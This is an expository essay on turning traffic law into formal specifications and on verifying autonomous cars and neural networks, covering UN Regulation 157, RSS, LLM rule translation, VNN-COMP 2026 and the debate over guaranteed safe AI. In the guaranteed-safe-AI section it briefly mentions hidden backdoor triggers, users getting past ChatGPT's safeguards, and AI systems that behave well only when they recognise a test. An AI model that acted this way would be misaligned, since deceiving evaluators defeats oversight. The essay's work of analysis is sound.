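UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, saves engineers some of this work. Paragraph 5.2.5.2 of the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the system to avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in from another lane, provided that

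TTC > v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the speed at which the car is catching up with the other vehicle. TTC is the time to collision (the gap divided by v_rel) when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The duty also applies only if the other vehicle holds a constant speed lower than the car's and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

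At a relative speed of 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the threshold is

11.1/12 + 0.35 ≈ 1.28 s

which corresponds to a gap of about 14.2 metres. If the gap is larger than that, the system must avoid the collision. If it is smaller, this paragraph does not require it to, although a more general duty to minimise risk still applies.

Multiplying both sides by v_rel shows where the formula comes from:

gap > 0.35 v_rel + v_rel²/(2 × 6)

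The right-hand side is the stopping distance calculated from relative speed, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 m/s². In effect, the regulation makes the system responsible for every such cut-in that a car with that delay and braking could handle.

The inequality belongs in the premise of the specification, and the conclusion is that no collision follows. An engineer might mistakenly require the car to keep TTC above the threshold, but the other driver decides how closely to cut in. The formula also did not settle every question of wording. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to clarify the regulation on several points, including "anticipated TTC" in the cut-in scenario.

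The regulation sets out minimum following distances in a table for speeds up to 60 km/h. The minimum time gap for a car rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the distance is 26.7 metres. Above 60 km/h, the system must follow national rules, which in Germany means the "sufficient" distance required by § 4(1).

Copying a formula out of a regulation can introduce errors too. *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024), which describes work on adding the regulation to the traffic simulator SUMO, prints the time gap as 1 + 0.36v seconds, where v is in metres per second. At 60 km/h that gives 7 seconds, or 117 metres. The official table fits 1 + 0.036v, so the printed formula is missing a zero. The wrong formula looks plausible, but a single comparison with the table reveals the error.

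A precise requirement can still be lenient. Alms and colleagues simulated cut-ins over a wide range of speeds and distances. A driver model based on the regulation's formula crashed in about 15 per cent of the low-speed cases and 21 per cent of the high-speed ones, compared with about 5 and 10 per cent for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, another published model. The researchers had filled the simulation with dangerous and sometimes unavoidable situations, so these percentages don't indicate crash rates on real roads, but they support the researchers' observation that even a simple real system could in some cases do better than the regulation demands.

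### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe driving that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed in 2017. It is not derived from any national law, as Maierhofer and colleagues point out in their intersection study. Its rule for following distance assumes the worst on both sides. The vehicle in front, at speed V, brakes as hard as it can, at B, and stops after

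V²/2B

The car behind, at speed v, takes a response time τ to react. In the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time, so it covers

vτ + ½aτ²

and reaches a speed of v + aτ. It then brakes at b, the least braking it promises to apply, and needs another

(v + aτ)²/2b

To avoid a collision, the gap at the start has to make up the difference:

d = vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)²/2b − V²/2B

If the result is negative, the car needs no gap beyond not touching. Take both cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² behind and at most 8 m/s² in front:

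d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.25 ≈ 79 m

If the car behind is guaranteed to brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 80.1 and the legal gap halves to about 39 metres.

An engineer who had proved only that 79 metres is enough would now have to start again, but the argument for the formula works for every speed, response time and acceleration, and for every pair of braking values with b ≤ B. When b ≤ B, the speed difference between the two cars can only change in one direction while both are moving, so once the gap starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and d is exactly the distance that keeps the final gap from being negative. When a regulator changes b from 4 to 6, the theorem still holds and the engineer only has to insert the new value.

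The condition b ≤ B is easy to overlook. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the response time is 2 seconds, the car behind doesn't accelerate, and it can brake at 10 m/s² while the one in front brakes at only 5 m/s². The formula gives a distance of 15 metres. But the car behind would gain 20 metres in the four seconds it needs to slow to the front car's speed, so the two collide. Maierhofer and colleagues state the condition in their motorway study as an assumption that vehicles in front can brake harder than those behind. A revision that broke this condition would need a new proof and a new formula.

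Raising b shortens the required gap only by assuming better brakes or a better road, so the manufacturer also has to show that the car meets the revised assumption. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², it would need 55 metres, and the new distance of 39 metres would be far too short.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers of safety models have to consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. It does not fix the numerical values, which suits a theorem that treats them as parameters. The proof covers a range of values, and a regulator or manufacturer chooses the values for a particular country or road.

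A comparison at 60 km/h shows that the choice matters a great deal. The first row and the last two assume that both vehicles are travelling at that speed.

| Source of the rule | Braking behind / in front (m/s²) | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues, for § 4(1) StVO | 10 / 10.5 | 5.7 m |
| UN Regulation 157 | none, fixed time gap of 1.6 s | 26.7 m |
| RSS, weaker braking behind | 4 / 8 | 30.2 m |
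| RSS, stronger braking behind | 6 / 8 | 17.2 m |

Regulation 157 sets a distance for normal driving, while the other three figures are the shortest distances that would prevent a crash under the stated assumptions. Even so, a manufacturer could prove that its car keeps a "safe distance" and mean anything from 6 to 30 metres.

### What happened when researchers tried the rules on real traffic

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway rules against more than 2,500 recorded vehicle journeys, each several seconds long. About 63 per cent of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 78 per cent respected the speed limit, and only 37 per cent obeyed all eight rules that the recordings could test. Compliance was 100 per cent for some rules, including the bans on reversing and on stopping, but no recorded vehicle stopped or reversed. These perfect scores show that the formulas raise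 no false alarms in ordinary traffic, but not whether they would detect a violation.

The low score for distance is probably due both to drivers tailgating and to the formula being too strict. With the researchers' braking values, the formula requires only a short gap at equal speeds, so many of the violations are probably real. But a car at 126 km/h that comes up behind a lorry at 80 km/h needs a gap of 48 metres. Drivers who pull out to overtake when they are slightly closer than that break the rule as written, though a court might excuse them under the words "as a rule".

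Esterle and colleagues formalised rules for dual carriageways and tested them on recordings of drivers merging in Germany and China. German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8 per cent of the time and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The recordings also helped the researchers find mistakes in their definitions.

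The most useful legal finding by Esterle and colleagues was that two rules in the StVO contradict each other where both apply. When a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others in alternately. But traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has priority over traffic joining it, and the text doesn't make the first rule an exception to the second. Courts have often divided the blame after an accident of this kind, which may be fair to the drivers, but a programmer still doesn't know which vehicle should give way. Esterle and colleagues asked for the regulation to be clarified.

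Software could look for conflicts between traffic rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling each rule as a timed automaton, a diagram of states with clocks attached, and running several together to find clashes. The paper previews research and does not present a finished tool.

The intersection study tested five rules, on stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, signed priority and left turns, on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. At two real German intersections, about 90 per cent of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule. The researchers considered this low because most of the vehicles never had to pass a stop sign. Many of the vehicles that broke the rule had rolled slowly over the line. The formula required them to stand still for three seconds, so a driver who stopped for two would also have failed.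 In the simulations, about 18 per cent of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, mostly because they stopped slightly too late.

The study left out pedestrians, cyclists and blocked views, so it would not help with the rule that the example car has to follow when it turns into a side road and somebody is waiting at the kerb. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* praises the German formalisations but says they lack the verification needed to show that they would benefit real driving systems. Recorded human traffic can reveal a badly written rule, but a self-driving car may get into situations that the recordings don't contain.

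### Translation by language models

Formalising nine rules took a team of researchers and a lot of legal reading. A national traffic code contains hundreds of rules, so developers have tried to automate the work with language models.

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line. The model had to translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language in which a rule consists of a conclusion and a list of conditions. Given nineteen worked examples, it translated 60 per cent of the rules correctly. When the researchers first rewrote the rules in simpler, more regular English, it translated only 55 per cent correctly. Their own method gave no examples, but told the model to identify who must do what, describe the driving scene with its unstated background facts, write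 the logic, and explain the result. With this method, the model translated 75 per cent correctly.

With twenty rules, those scores mean 12, 11 and 15 correct translations, so the ranking depends on a few cases. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Current models are much more capable and might do better, but the kinds of errors may change less. The researchers gave the model a list of 60 standard terms but let it invent others, and they had no procedure for checking the new ones. If one rule uses "driving_on" and another uses "travelling_on", a program treats the terms as unrelated, so a prohibition may never apply to any car.

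Results in other fields are similar. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, found that language models wrote grammatically valid LTL formulas more than 90 per cent of the time. But in open-ended tasks, no study reported a semantic error rate below 10 per cent. A verification tool rejects an invalid formula at once, but it will check a car against a valid formula even if that formula expresses the wrong rule.

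*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports encouraging accuracy overall, but two recurrent failures. On one requirement, the models consistently misused "if … then", contradicting the original text. On another, they mishandled logic that depended on who was acting, and the paper recommends that people check all formulas of that type. Mistakes with "if … then" can be serious. Reversing "if the light is red, the car is stationary" gives "if the car is stationary, the light is red", which lets the car drive through a red light and forbids it to stand still at a green one.

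Much higher scores are possible in narrow domains. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates instructions for robots into logical formulas and asks the user for help when it is unsure. With a target of 99 per cent, it produced the correct formula 99.2 per cent of the time and asked for help in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Its developers had calibrated it on 200 instructions similar to the test instructions. Traffic law has no comparable set of translated examples, and lawyers may disagree about which translations are correct.

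Even 99 per cent accuracy would not be enough to skip the review. If a model translates 100 rules and each translation has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are right is about 37 per cent. Nobody would know which translations to correct without checking them all. The models can still do much of the drafting, and the explanations they write beside each formula help a lawyer follow it.

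A language model also can't recover a meaning that the text doesn't have. *LTLGuard* (2026) tested small language models on requirements that included one in English so garbled that the system's developers couldn't work out its meaning even with the reference formula. No version of their system translated it as expected. Legal drafting is rarely that bad, but the StVO's merging rules contradict each other, which presents the same difficulty. A language model would probably resolve the contradiction without mentioning it, when it should report it.

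### Whether formalisation removes useful discretion

Some vagueness in the law is deliberate. A word like "sufficient" lets a court deal fairly with circumstances that the drafters did not foresee. A fixed number also lets a manufacturer work out exactly how little it must do to comply. Under a three-second limit for restoring the gap, a car could tailgate for 2.9 seconds after every cut-in without breaking the rule.

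Maierhofer and colleagues explain the vagueness of traffic rules differently, arguing that courts often have to decide cases with little evidence. They think precise rules now make sense because autonomous vehicles record what happens around them. This argument is convincing for distances and speeds, where a judge once had to rely on witnesses, but less so for a term such as "good reason", because somebody would still have to judge the reason even with a perfect recording of the drive.

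The StVO forbids drivers to go so slowly, without good reason, that they impede traffic. In their motorway study, Maierhofer and colleagues formalise this rule with allowances only for poor visibility, lower speed limits ahead and a slow vehicle in front. On an empty motorway without a speed limit, their formula requires a car to travel at roughly 78 km/h or more. A car driving to the next exit at 60 km/h on a damaged tyre violates the formula, though a court might well accept the damage as a good reason.

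The engineer could instead leave the term open:

G( impedes_traffic ⇒ good_reason )

A tool can still work with the formula even though it leaves good_reason undefined. If the engineer proves that the car never impedes traffic, the rule holds however a court later defines a good reason. If the tool finds a situation in which the car does impede traffic, it can return "undetermined" and pass the case to a person. The engineer can also partly define the term by listing a few reasons that certainly count and leaving the rest open. For a rule about distance, a regulator could set one figure below which a car is always in breach and a higher one above which it always complies, and leave the range between them to human judgement.

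Regulation 157 already combines closed and open terms. It gives an exact formula for cut-ins, but paragraph 5.1.1 also forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" and requires the system to be free of unreasonable risk. A manufacturer can prove that its system satisfies the cut-in condition, but it still has to persuade an assessor that the system meets the general duty. This duty also limits how far manufacturers can game the formula, because a car that exploits the exact threshold can still pose an unreasonable risk.

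Some legal distinctions depend on more than a car's movements. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because it has calculated that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The two may move identically, so a formula about positions and speeds cannot distinguish them. The specification would also need terms for the information the car acted on, and the manufacturer would have to record that information.

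If every formula contains an open term, a proof establishes very little, and the regulator is back to judging each case by hand. The car's software also can't wait for a ruling on whether a damaged tyre is a good enough reason to slow down. It has to decide within a fraction of a second, so the engineer needs a working definition in any case. If the specification marks the term as open, an assessor can see that this definition is the manufacturer's own choice and can challenge it without reopening the rest of the proof.

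## Testing whether current tools can check the requirement

Lawyers and engineers may agree on a formula that no current tool can check on a real car. If the regulator makes it binding, manufacturers have to submit weaker evidence than the rule demands, and assessors have to decide how much weaker is acceptable. A regulator can find out beforehand whether tools can check the formula by testing a draft on a few reference systems, which are machines or simulations that outsiders can fully inspect.

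### Trying a draft rule on reference systems

If the draft is again the crossing rule, that the car is never on the crossing while a person is, engineers could try to check it on three versions of the example car: one with the half-second reaction delay, which should pass, one with a 1.2-second delay, which should fail, and one that never moves. The car that never moves also passes, so the draft is incomplete. Fisher and colleagues give a similar example from aviation, where an automated air traffic controller could keep the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They recommend that regulators also specify how busy a system has to be, for instance by setting the longest acceptable wait for take-off in safe conditions.

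A trial can only test requirements that somebody has written down. Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for missing requirements by examining how authorities license people, including the abilities that licensing takes for granted. No rule tells a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings, because any pilot would notice if one came off, but software would need an explicit requirement to check. Some tests designed for people also don't transfer to software. A written exam works for people because their memory is limited, but a program could memorise the answers without being able to apply them.

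The regulator also needs a reference system about as complex as the products manufacturers want to sell, and preferably a physical one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an existing robot arm that grasps space debris. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for the arm, such as avoiding collisions and applying the right force, in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning. They checked the system with proofs and runtime monitors, and the monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. But some requirements that seemed to be satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware, which a regulator with only a simulator would have missed.

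A public test environment lets several teams try to check the same draft requirement, so one team's inexperience is less likely to make a workable rule look uncheckable. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a robotics competition in a simulated warehouse that could be used this way. Farrell and colleagues report that researchers used it to monitor the distance between an overhead robot and a human worker, with limits derived from standards for collaborative robots.

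When engineers try the crossing rule on the example car, they find that different parts of it need different evidence:

| Part of the requirement | How engineers can check it |
|---|---|
| A car that detects a person from 8 metres and can brake at 5 m/s² stops in time | By proof, before use |
| The road has enough grip for 5 m/s² | By a monitor, during operation |
| The car detects anyone on the crossing from 8 metres | By statistical testing |

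If a proof is possible before use, the regulator can require one for every version it permits, and should publish the assumptions the proof may rely on.

Where engineers can only check a condition during operation, the rule should require a monitor, a safe response and a time limit for that response. This works only if the warning comes early enough. Fisher and colleagues point out that monitoring is unsuitable for properties that a system must never violate, even if the monitor detects the violation. A monitor that detects poor grip 50 metres before the crossing gives the car time to slow down, but one that only detects that the car has hit someone is too late to prevent the collision.

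For the part of the requirement that can only be tested statistically, the regulator should set a maximum failure rate and a confidence level, list the conditions and groups of people that the test must cover, and say when the result expires. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a million safe test miles support a claim about failure rates only in the same operating domain. The claim may no longer hold if people get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

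The regulator can also require a second sensor. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. But fog could make a camera and a laser scanner fail together, so the manufacturer would also have to provide evidence that the failures are independent.

Some drafts contain a part that fits none of these categories, such as a duty to drive "considerately". The regulator then has to redraft that part or mark it as an open term.

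### Which methods suit which decisions

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as an autopilot that keeps an aircraft level. The rules layer follows explicit rules, such as the rules of the air. The principles layer takes over in exceptional situations, when the system has to consider breaking a rule. For example, a drone that is about to crash may have to leave its permitted area to avoid falling on people. Simple machines may need very little of the principles layer, since a machine like a robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off when something goes wrong.

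The table gives their 2020 assessment of how far each verification method had reached.

| Method | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Needs coarse models or special techniques for continuous motion | Widely used | Used for some high-level and ethical decisions |
| Theorem proving | Used, for example on NASA aerospace systems | Widely used | Rare |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | Needs techniques for continuous physics | Main area of use | Needs techniques for complex reasoning |
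| Runtime monitoring | Used | Widely used | Some proposals for "ethical governors" |
| Testing | Common | Common | No known proposals |

The rules layer is the easiest to verify because its choices are discrete, such as whether to wait or go, and a tool can list them. The reactions layer is harder because speed and position vary continuously, so an engineer has to simplify them or reason about equations. The main difficulty with the principles layer is writing the principle down at all.

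Researchers have used model checking on autonomous robots far more than other formal methods. Of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues surveyed, 130 used model checking, 24 runtime verification and 18 theorem proving. Only 31 applied formal methods to a robot with a machine-learning component or something similar. A regulator should therefore expect good tools for explicit decision logic and be more cautious about requirements that depend on learned behaviour.

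A reference trial has to include the whole vehicle, because checking each layer separately can miss faults that arise when the layers interact. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe an autonomous car with three sensible components. A planner drew the path, a safety system braked hard if the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle, and a steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. On a tight turn beside a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car drift off its path towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of the junction. The design was sound in principle but had unfortunate parameters for the planned paths.

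### How a tool verifies a neural network

The car's decisions in every layer depend on what it perceives, and a neural network usually does the perceiving. A network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and passes on a result. In the most common type, the ReLU, the neuron replaces a negative sum with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

To verify a network, a tool needs an input region and an output property, and it tries to show that every input in the region gives an output with the property. For an image classifier, engineers usually choose a photograph p and a small number ε, and ask whether

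for every image x with |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε at every position i, the network gives x the correct label of p

This property is called local robustness. With ε = 2/255, each colour value may move up or down by up to two of its 255 steps. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the region contains 5³⁰⁷² different images. That number has more than 2,000 digits, so nobody could test every image.

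Tools use bound propagation instead, which means calculating limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose a tiny network decides how much a car should slow down, in metres per second, when it is x metres to one side of its lane's centre. Here x lies between −1 and 1, and the network computes

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

The property is that y never exceeds 1.5. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so adding their upper limits gives a limit of 2 for y, which is too high to prove the property. The true maximum of y is 1 because a and b are never positive at the same time, but adding the limits doesn't take that into account.

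Better tools bound each neuron with sloping lines. If a neuron's sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1, and the tool can adjust α to get the tightest result. In the example, the upper lines are a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

When the lines are still too loose, the tool branches by picking a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative and treating the two cases separately, because the neuron's output follows a straight line within each case. In the example, b is 0 when x is at least 0, and a is 0 when x is at most 0, so after one split even the simple limits are enough to show that y is at most 1.

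Branching can get out of hand, because each split may double the number of cases, and 30 splits can produce more than a billion. There is a good reason to think that no clever method will always avoid this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that encode logic puzzles of a type called 3-SAT. A puzzle consists of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the solver has to choose true or false for each letter so that all the conditions hold. If true is 1 and false is 0, a single neuron can represent this condition:

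max(0, C − A − B)

Each condition's neuron outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. An engineer can add up these outputs, use a few more neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1, and run a verifier to check whether the total can reach 0. A verifier that was always exact and fast could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

This limit applies to the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 encoded puzzles, which had up to 100 letters each.

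### What the tools could solve in 2026

The competition, held in July 2026, gave 13 tools the same 3,373 problems in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Its results varied a great deal between kinds of network:

| Task | Parameters in each network | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
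|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Sorting small photographs with a vision transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Sorting large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |

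A network's size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem on a network with 138 million parameters, partly because some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. It did worse on vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller, because their internal operations are harder to bound.

The tools solved 36 problems on the traffic-sign networks, all by finding counterexamples rather than proving robustness. Yet in ordinary tests these networks correctly recognised 82 to 96 per cent of German signs. If a regulator had used the networks as reference systems for a draft rule on robustness, it would have learned that tools could usually check the rule and that the networks usually failed it.

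The overall share of 94 per cent is a poor guide to how often a manufacturer would succeed. Researchers chose some of the problems to be hard and removed those that simpler methods could solve. They also made some networks easier to verify than commercial ones. The transformers have only two or three layers, and the object detector is a reduced version of a well-known system that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The selection of problems also changes every year. The 2026 contest had 24 sets of problems in its main track, while *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 for the previous contest, so the overall scores are not comparable.

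Tests on complete sets of images give a better indication. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network trained to be provably robust. It classified 84 per cent of 10,000 small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved it correct and robust at ε = 2/255 for 66 per cent. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each image and ran out of time on 658 of them. A network of the same design, trained for changes of 8/255, classified only about 57 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 35 per cent. A rule that demands more robustness may therefore make a network less accurate, and the regulator should measure that loss of accuracy during the trial.

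Verification tools can improve quickly on a fixed set of problems. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, some problems took days and some never finished. Three tools have now solved all 186 problems, each within 116 seconds. A regulator should therefore repeat its trials every few years, since a requirement that could once only be tested statistically may have become provable.

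Eight of the 13 tools also returned at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect, or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such results and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts may be too low, because a false safety result is usually discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while no other tool proved more than 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the researchers who set the problems had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound tools.

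Rounding also causes problems. In earlier contests, the organisers accepted counterexamples that narrowly missed the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within its limits. A regulation that relies on such tools also needs to specify how it treats borderline cases and which software and hardware the network must run on.

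An international standard for this kind of assessment, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), gives developers a method for choosing and applying formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Developers who follow it state which property they are assessing and over what range of inputs. The standard applies to neural networks in general, so a vehicle regulator that cites it still has to decide how large ε should be and which photographs to use.

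### Why robustness does not establish recognition

Local robustness is easy to specify because it needs only a photograph, a label and a limit on how much the image may change. To specify "recognise every pedestrian", engineers would have to define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, including people in costumes, people half hidden by a van and children crouching to tie a shoe. If they could write a formula that decided whether an image belonged to that set, the car could use it to detect pedestrians and would not need the network.

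A proof that a network is robust around some photographs doesn't show that it can recognize pedestrians in general. A network that labels every image "pedestrian" is perfectly robust around every photograph of a pedestrian. A car that used it would never move, so a trial must also include photographs of empty crossings. Even then, the proof covers only images almost identical to those in the test set. Replacing the pedestrian with someone in a different coat, or moving the same pedestrian one step to the left, changes thousands of pixels by far more than 2/255.

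One set of problems in the 2026 competition involved small movements of a robot's camera, which is closer to what happens in practice. The winner solved 99 of 100, but the movements, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, were smaller than those of a car's camera when somebody closes the door.

Engineers can cover larger changes by placing an image-generating network in front of the one being tested. In another set of problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. The tool then checks whether the tested network estimates the distance correctly. The input region has five dimensions instead of thousands, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. In the notation M, E ⊨ S, the generator becomes part of E, and somebody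 has to show that it represents real roads well enough.

Verification works best on networks whose inputs are physical quantities. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can state a requirement over a range of situations. They can do the same for a network that controls a car's distance from the vehicle ahead. On a set of 50 adaptive-cruise-control problems, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and found counterexamples to the other 16. For the crossing rule, a regulator could therefore demand a proof of what the car does once it has located the person, and statistical evidence that it locates the person.

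### What cheaper proofs change

AI is making verification tools much less work to build. Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and had no result marked as incorrect. The winning tool builds on research papers going back to 2018.

One of Vibecheck's developers, Stanley Bak, previously created nnenum, a conventionally written verifier that solved 1,378 problems in the same contest. The comparison somewhat favours Vibecheck, because nnenum entered fewer categories and ran without a graphics processor. The result suggests that a manufacturer or regulator with a few specialists could soon build a verifier for its own machines, though it does not show that a beginner could, because Bak is an expert in the field and an organiser of the competition.

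A regulator need not trust an AI-written program if the program produces a proof that a separate checker, like Lean's kernel, can examine. The competition doesn't yet require this of most neural-network verifiers. When a property fails, they supply a counterexample that anyone can test by running the network, but when they report that a property holds, the user has to trust their code. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for these positive answers as a longer-term goal. Until then, a regulator could at least require two tools with separately written code to agree.

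Cheaper proofs leave the choice of S and E where it was. An AI system can prove the braking theorem for the example car in seconds, but the theorem assumes that nobody steps onto the crossing once the car is within 8 metres. Suppose that the model of the car is accurate and the proof is correct. The car can then hit somebody only when an assumption fails, so

P(collision) ≤ P(an assumption fails)

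If people step out late at one crossing in 10,000, the proof guarantees only that at most one crossing in 10,000 ends in a collision. A longer or better-checked proof would not improve that figure. Only observations of real streets can supply it, and someone with the authority must decide whether it is low enough.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of argument to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it has a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that others can audit. In the notation for the car, the specification is S, and the world model covers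 E and the effects of M on it.

Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weakness of testing. Testers can miss serious faults, and a developer could hide a trigger for bad behaviour that is cryptographically hard to find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A sufficiently capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

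The main objection is that nobody can build a good enough world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, software could hardly get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says scientists have yet to identify about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but thinks anyone offering such software as a replacement for generally capable AI would be unable to compete.

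For Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model needs to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and it should be conservative where possible. The braking proof for the example car already works this way, since it needs only a minimum deceleration and no theory of rubber or asphalt. A model can also use a range of probabilities when the exact one is unknown.

Caution has a price, though. Suppose the manufacturer dropped the assumption about people stepping out and allowed for someone appearing 2 metres ahead at any moment. The car would then have to stop within 2 metres:

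0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 2

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 2.6 m/s, or 9 km/h. A proof for a car limited to that speed would be very convincing, but few people would want to ride in a car that slow. To let the car drive faster, the manufacturer has to make a stronger assumption about human behaviour, and that assumption is more likely to be false.

Social surroundings can be even harder to bound than physical ones. Fisher and colleagues discuss automated trading systems, whose environment consists largely of other trading systems. Their owners keep the designs secret, and each system reacts to the others, which can set off runaway feedback. Fisher and colleagues conclude that verification is of little value without a precise model of that environment. A driverless car faces a milder form of the problem when it meets another company's driverless car at a narrow junction.

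Engineers may be able to learn the world model from data instead of writing it by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for models that a machine learns as it acts and that tools can formally analyse. It cites research in which developers could measure the error introduced by simplifying the world. This partly answers the objection, because a proof can allow for an error of known size. But *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone do not make such a model safe. Errors can also enter through the machine's observations, memory, planning or actions, and later updates may preserve them. And developers can measure errors only in conditions they have data for. If a delivery robot learned its model of the pavement in summer, the error measured then does not limit how wrong the model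 could be on ice.

The objections are strongest against guarantees for general-purpose AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a system that never takes an action likely to harm a human, and acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise. For a car at a crossing, engineers can replace "harm" with a condition on two positions, and a few measurable assumptions may be enough. An agent that can write software, give advice and spend money affects people in far more ways than anyone has listed, so its developers would struggle to state what the world model has to contain.

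## Getting a proof accepted as regulatory evidence

Suppose the manufacturer of the example car has proved that the car stops before an occupied crossing, and sends the proof to the regulator. The assessor may be an expert on brakes but know nothing about proof assistants. The assessor has to decide whether the real car obeys the actual rule, but the proof only shows that S follows from M and E.

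### What the assessor has to establish

The claim M, E ⊨ S applies to the real car only if three further statements are true:

- M allows everything that the real car can do;
- E allows every situation that the car will meet;
- any drive that satisfies S also satisfies the rule.

M and E both allow any drive the real car makes on a real street, so by the proof that drive satisfies S, and therefore the rule. Each statement has to hold in only one direction. M can allow behaviour that the car never shows, E can include streets where nobody will ever drive it, and S can be stricter than the law. This pessimism may reduce the car's performance somewhat, but the argument remains valid.

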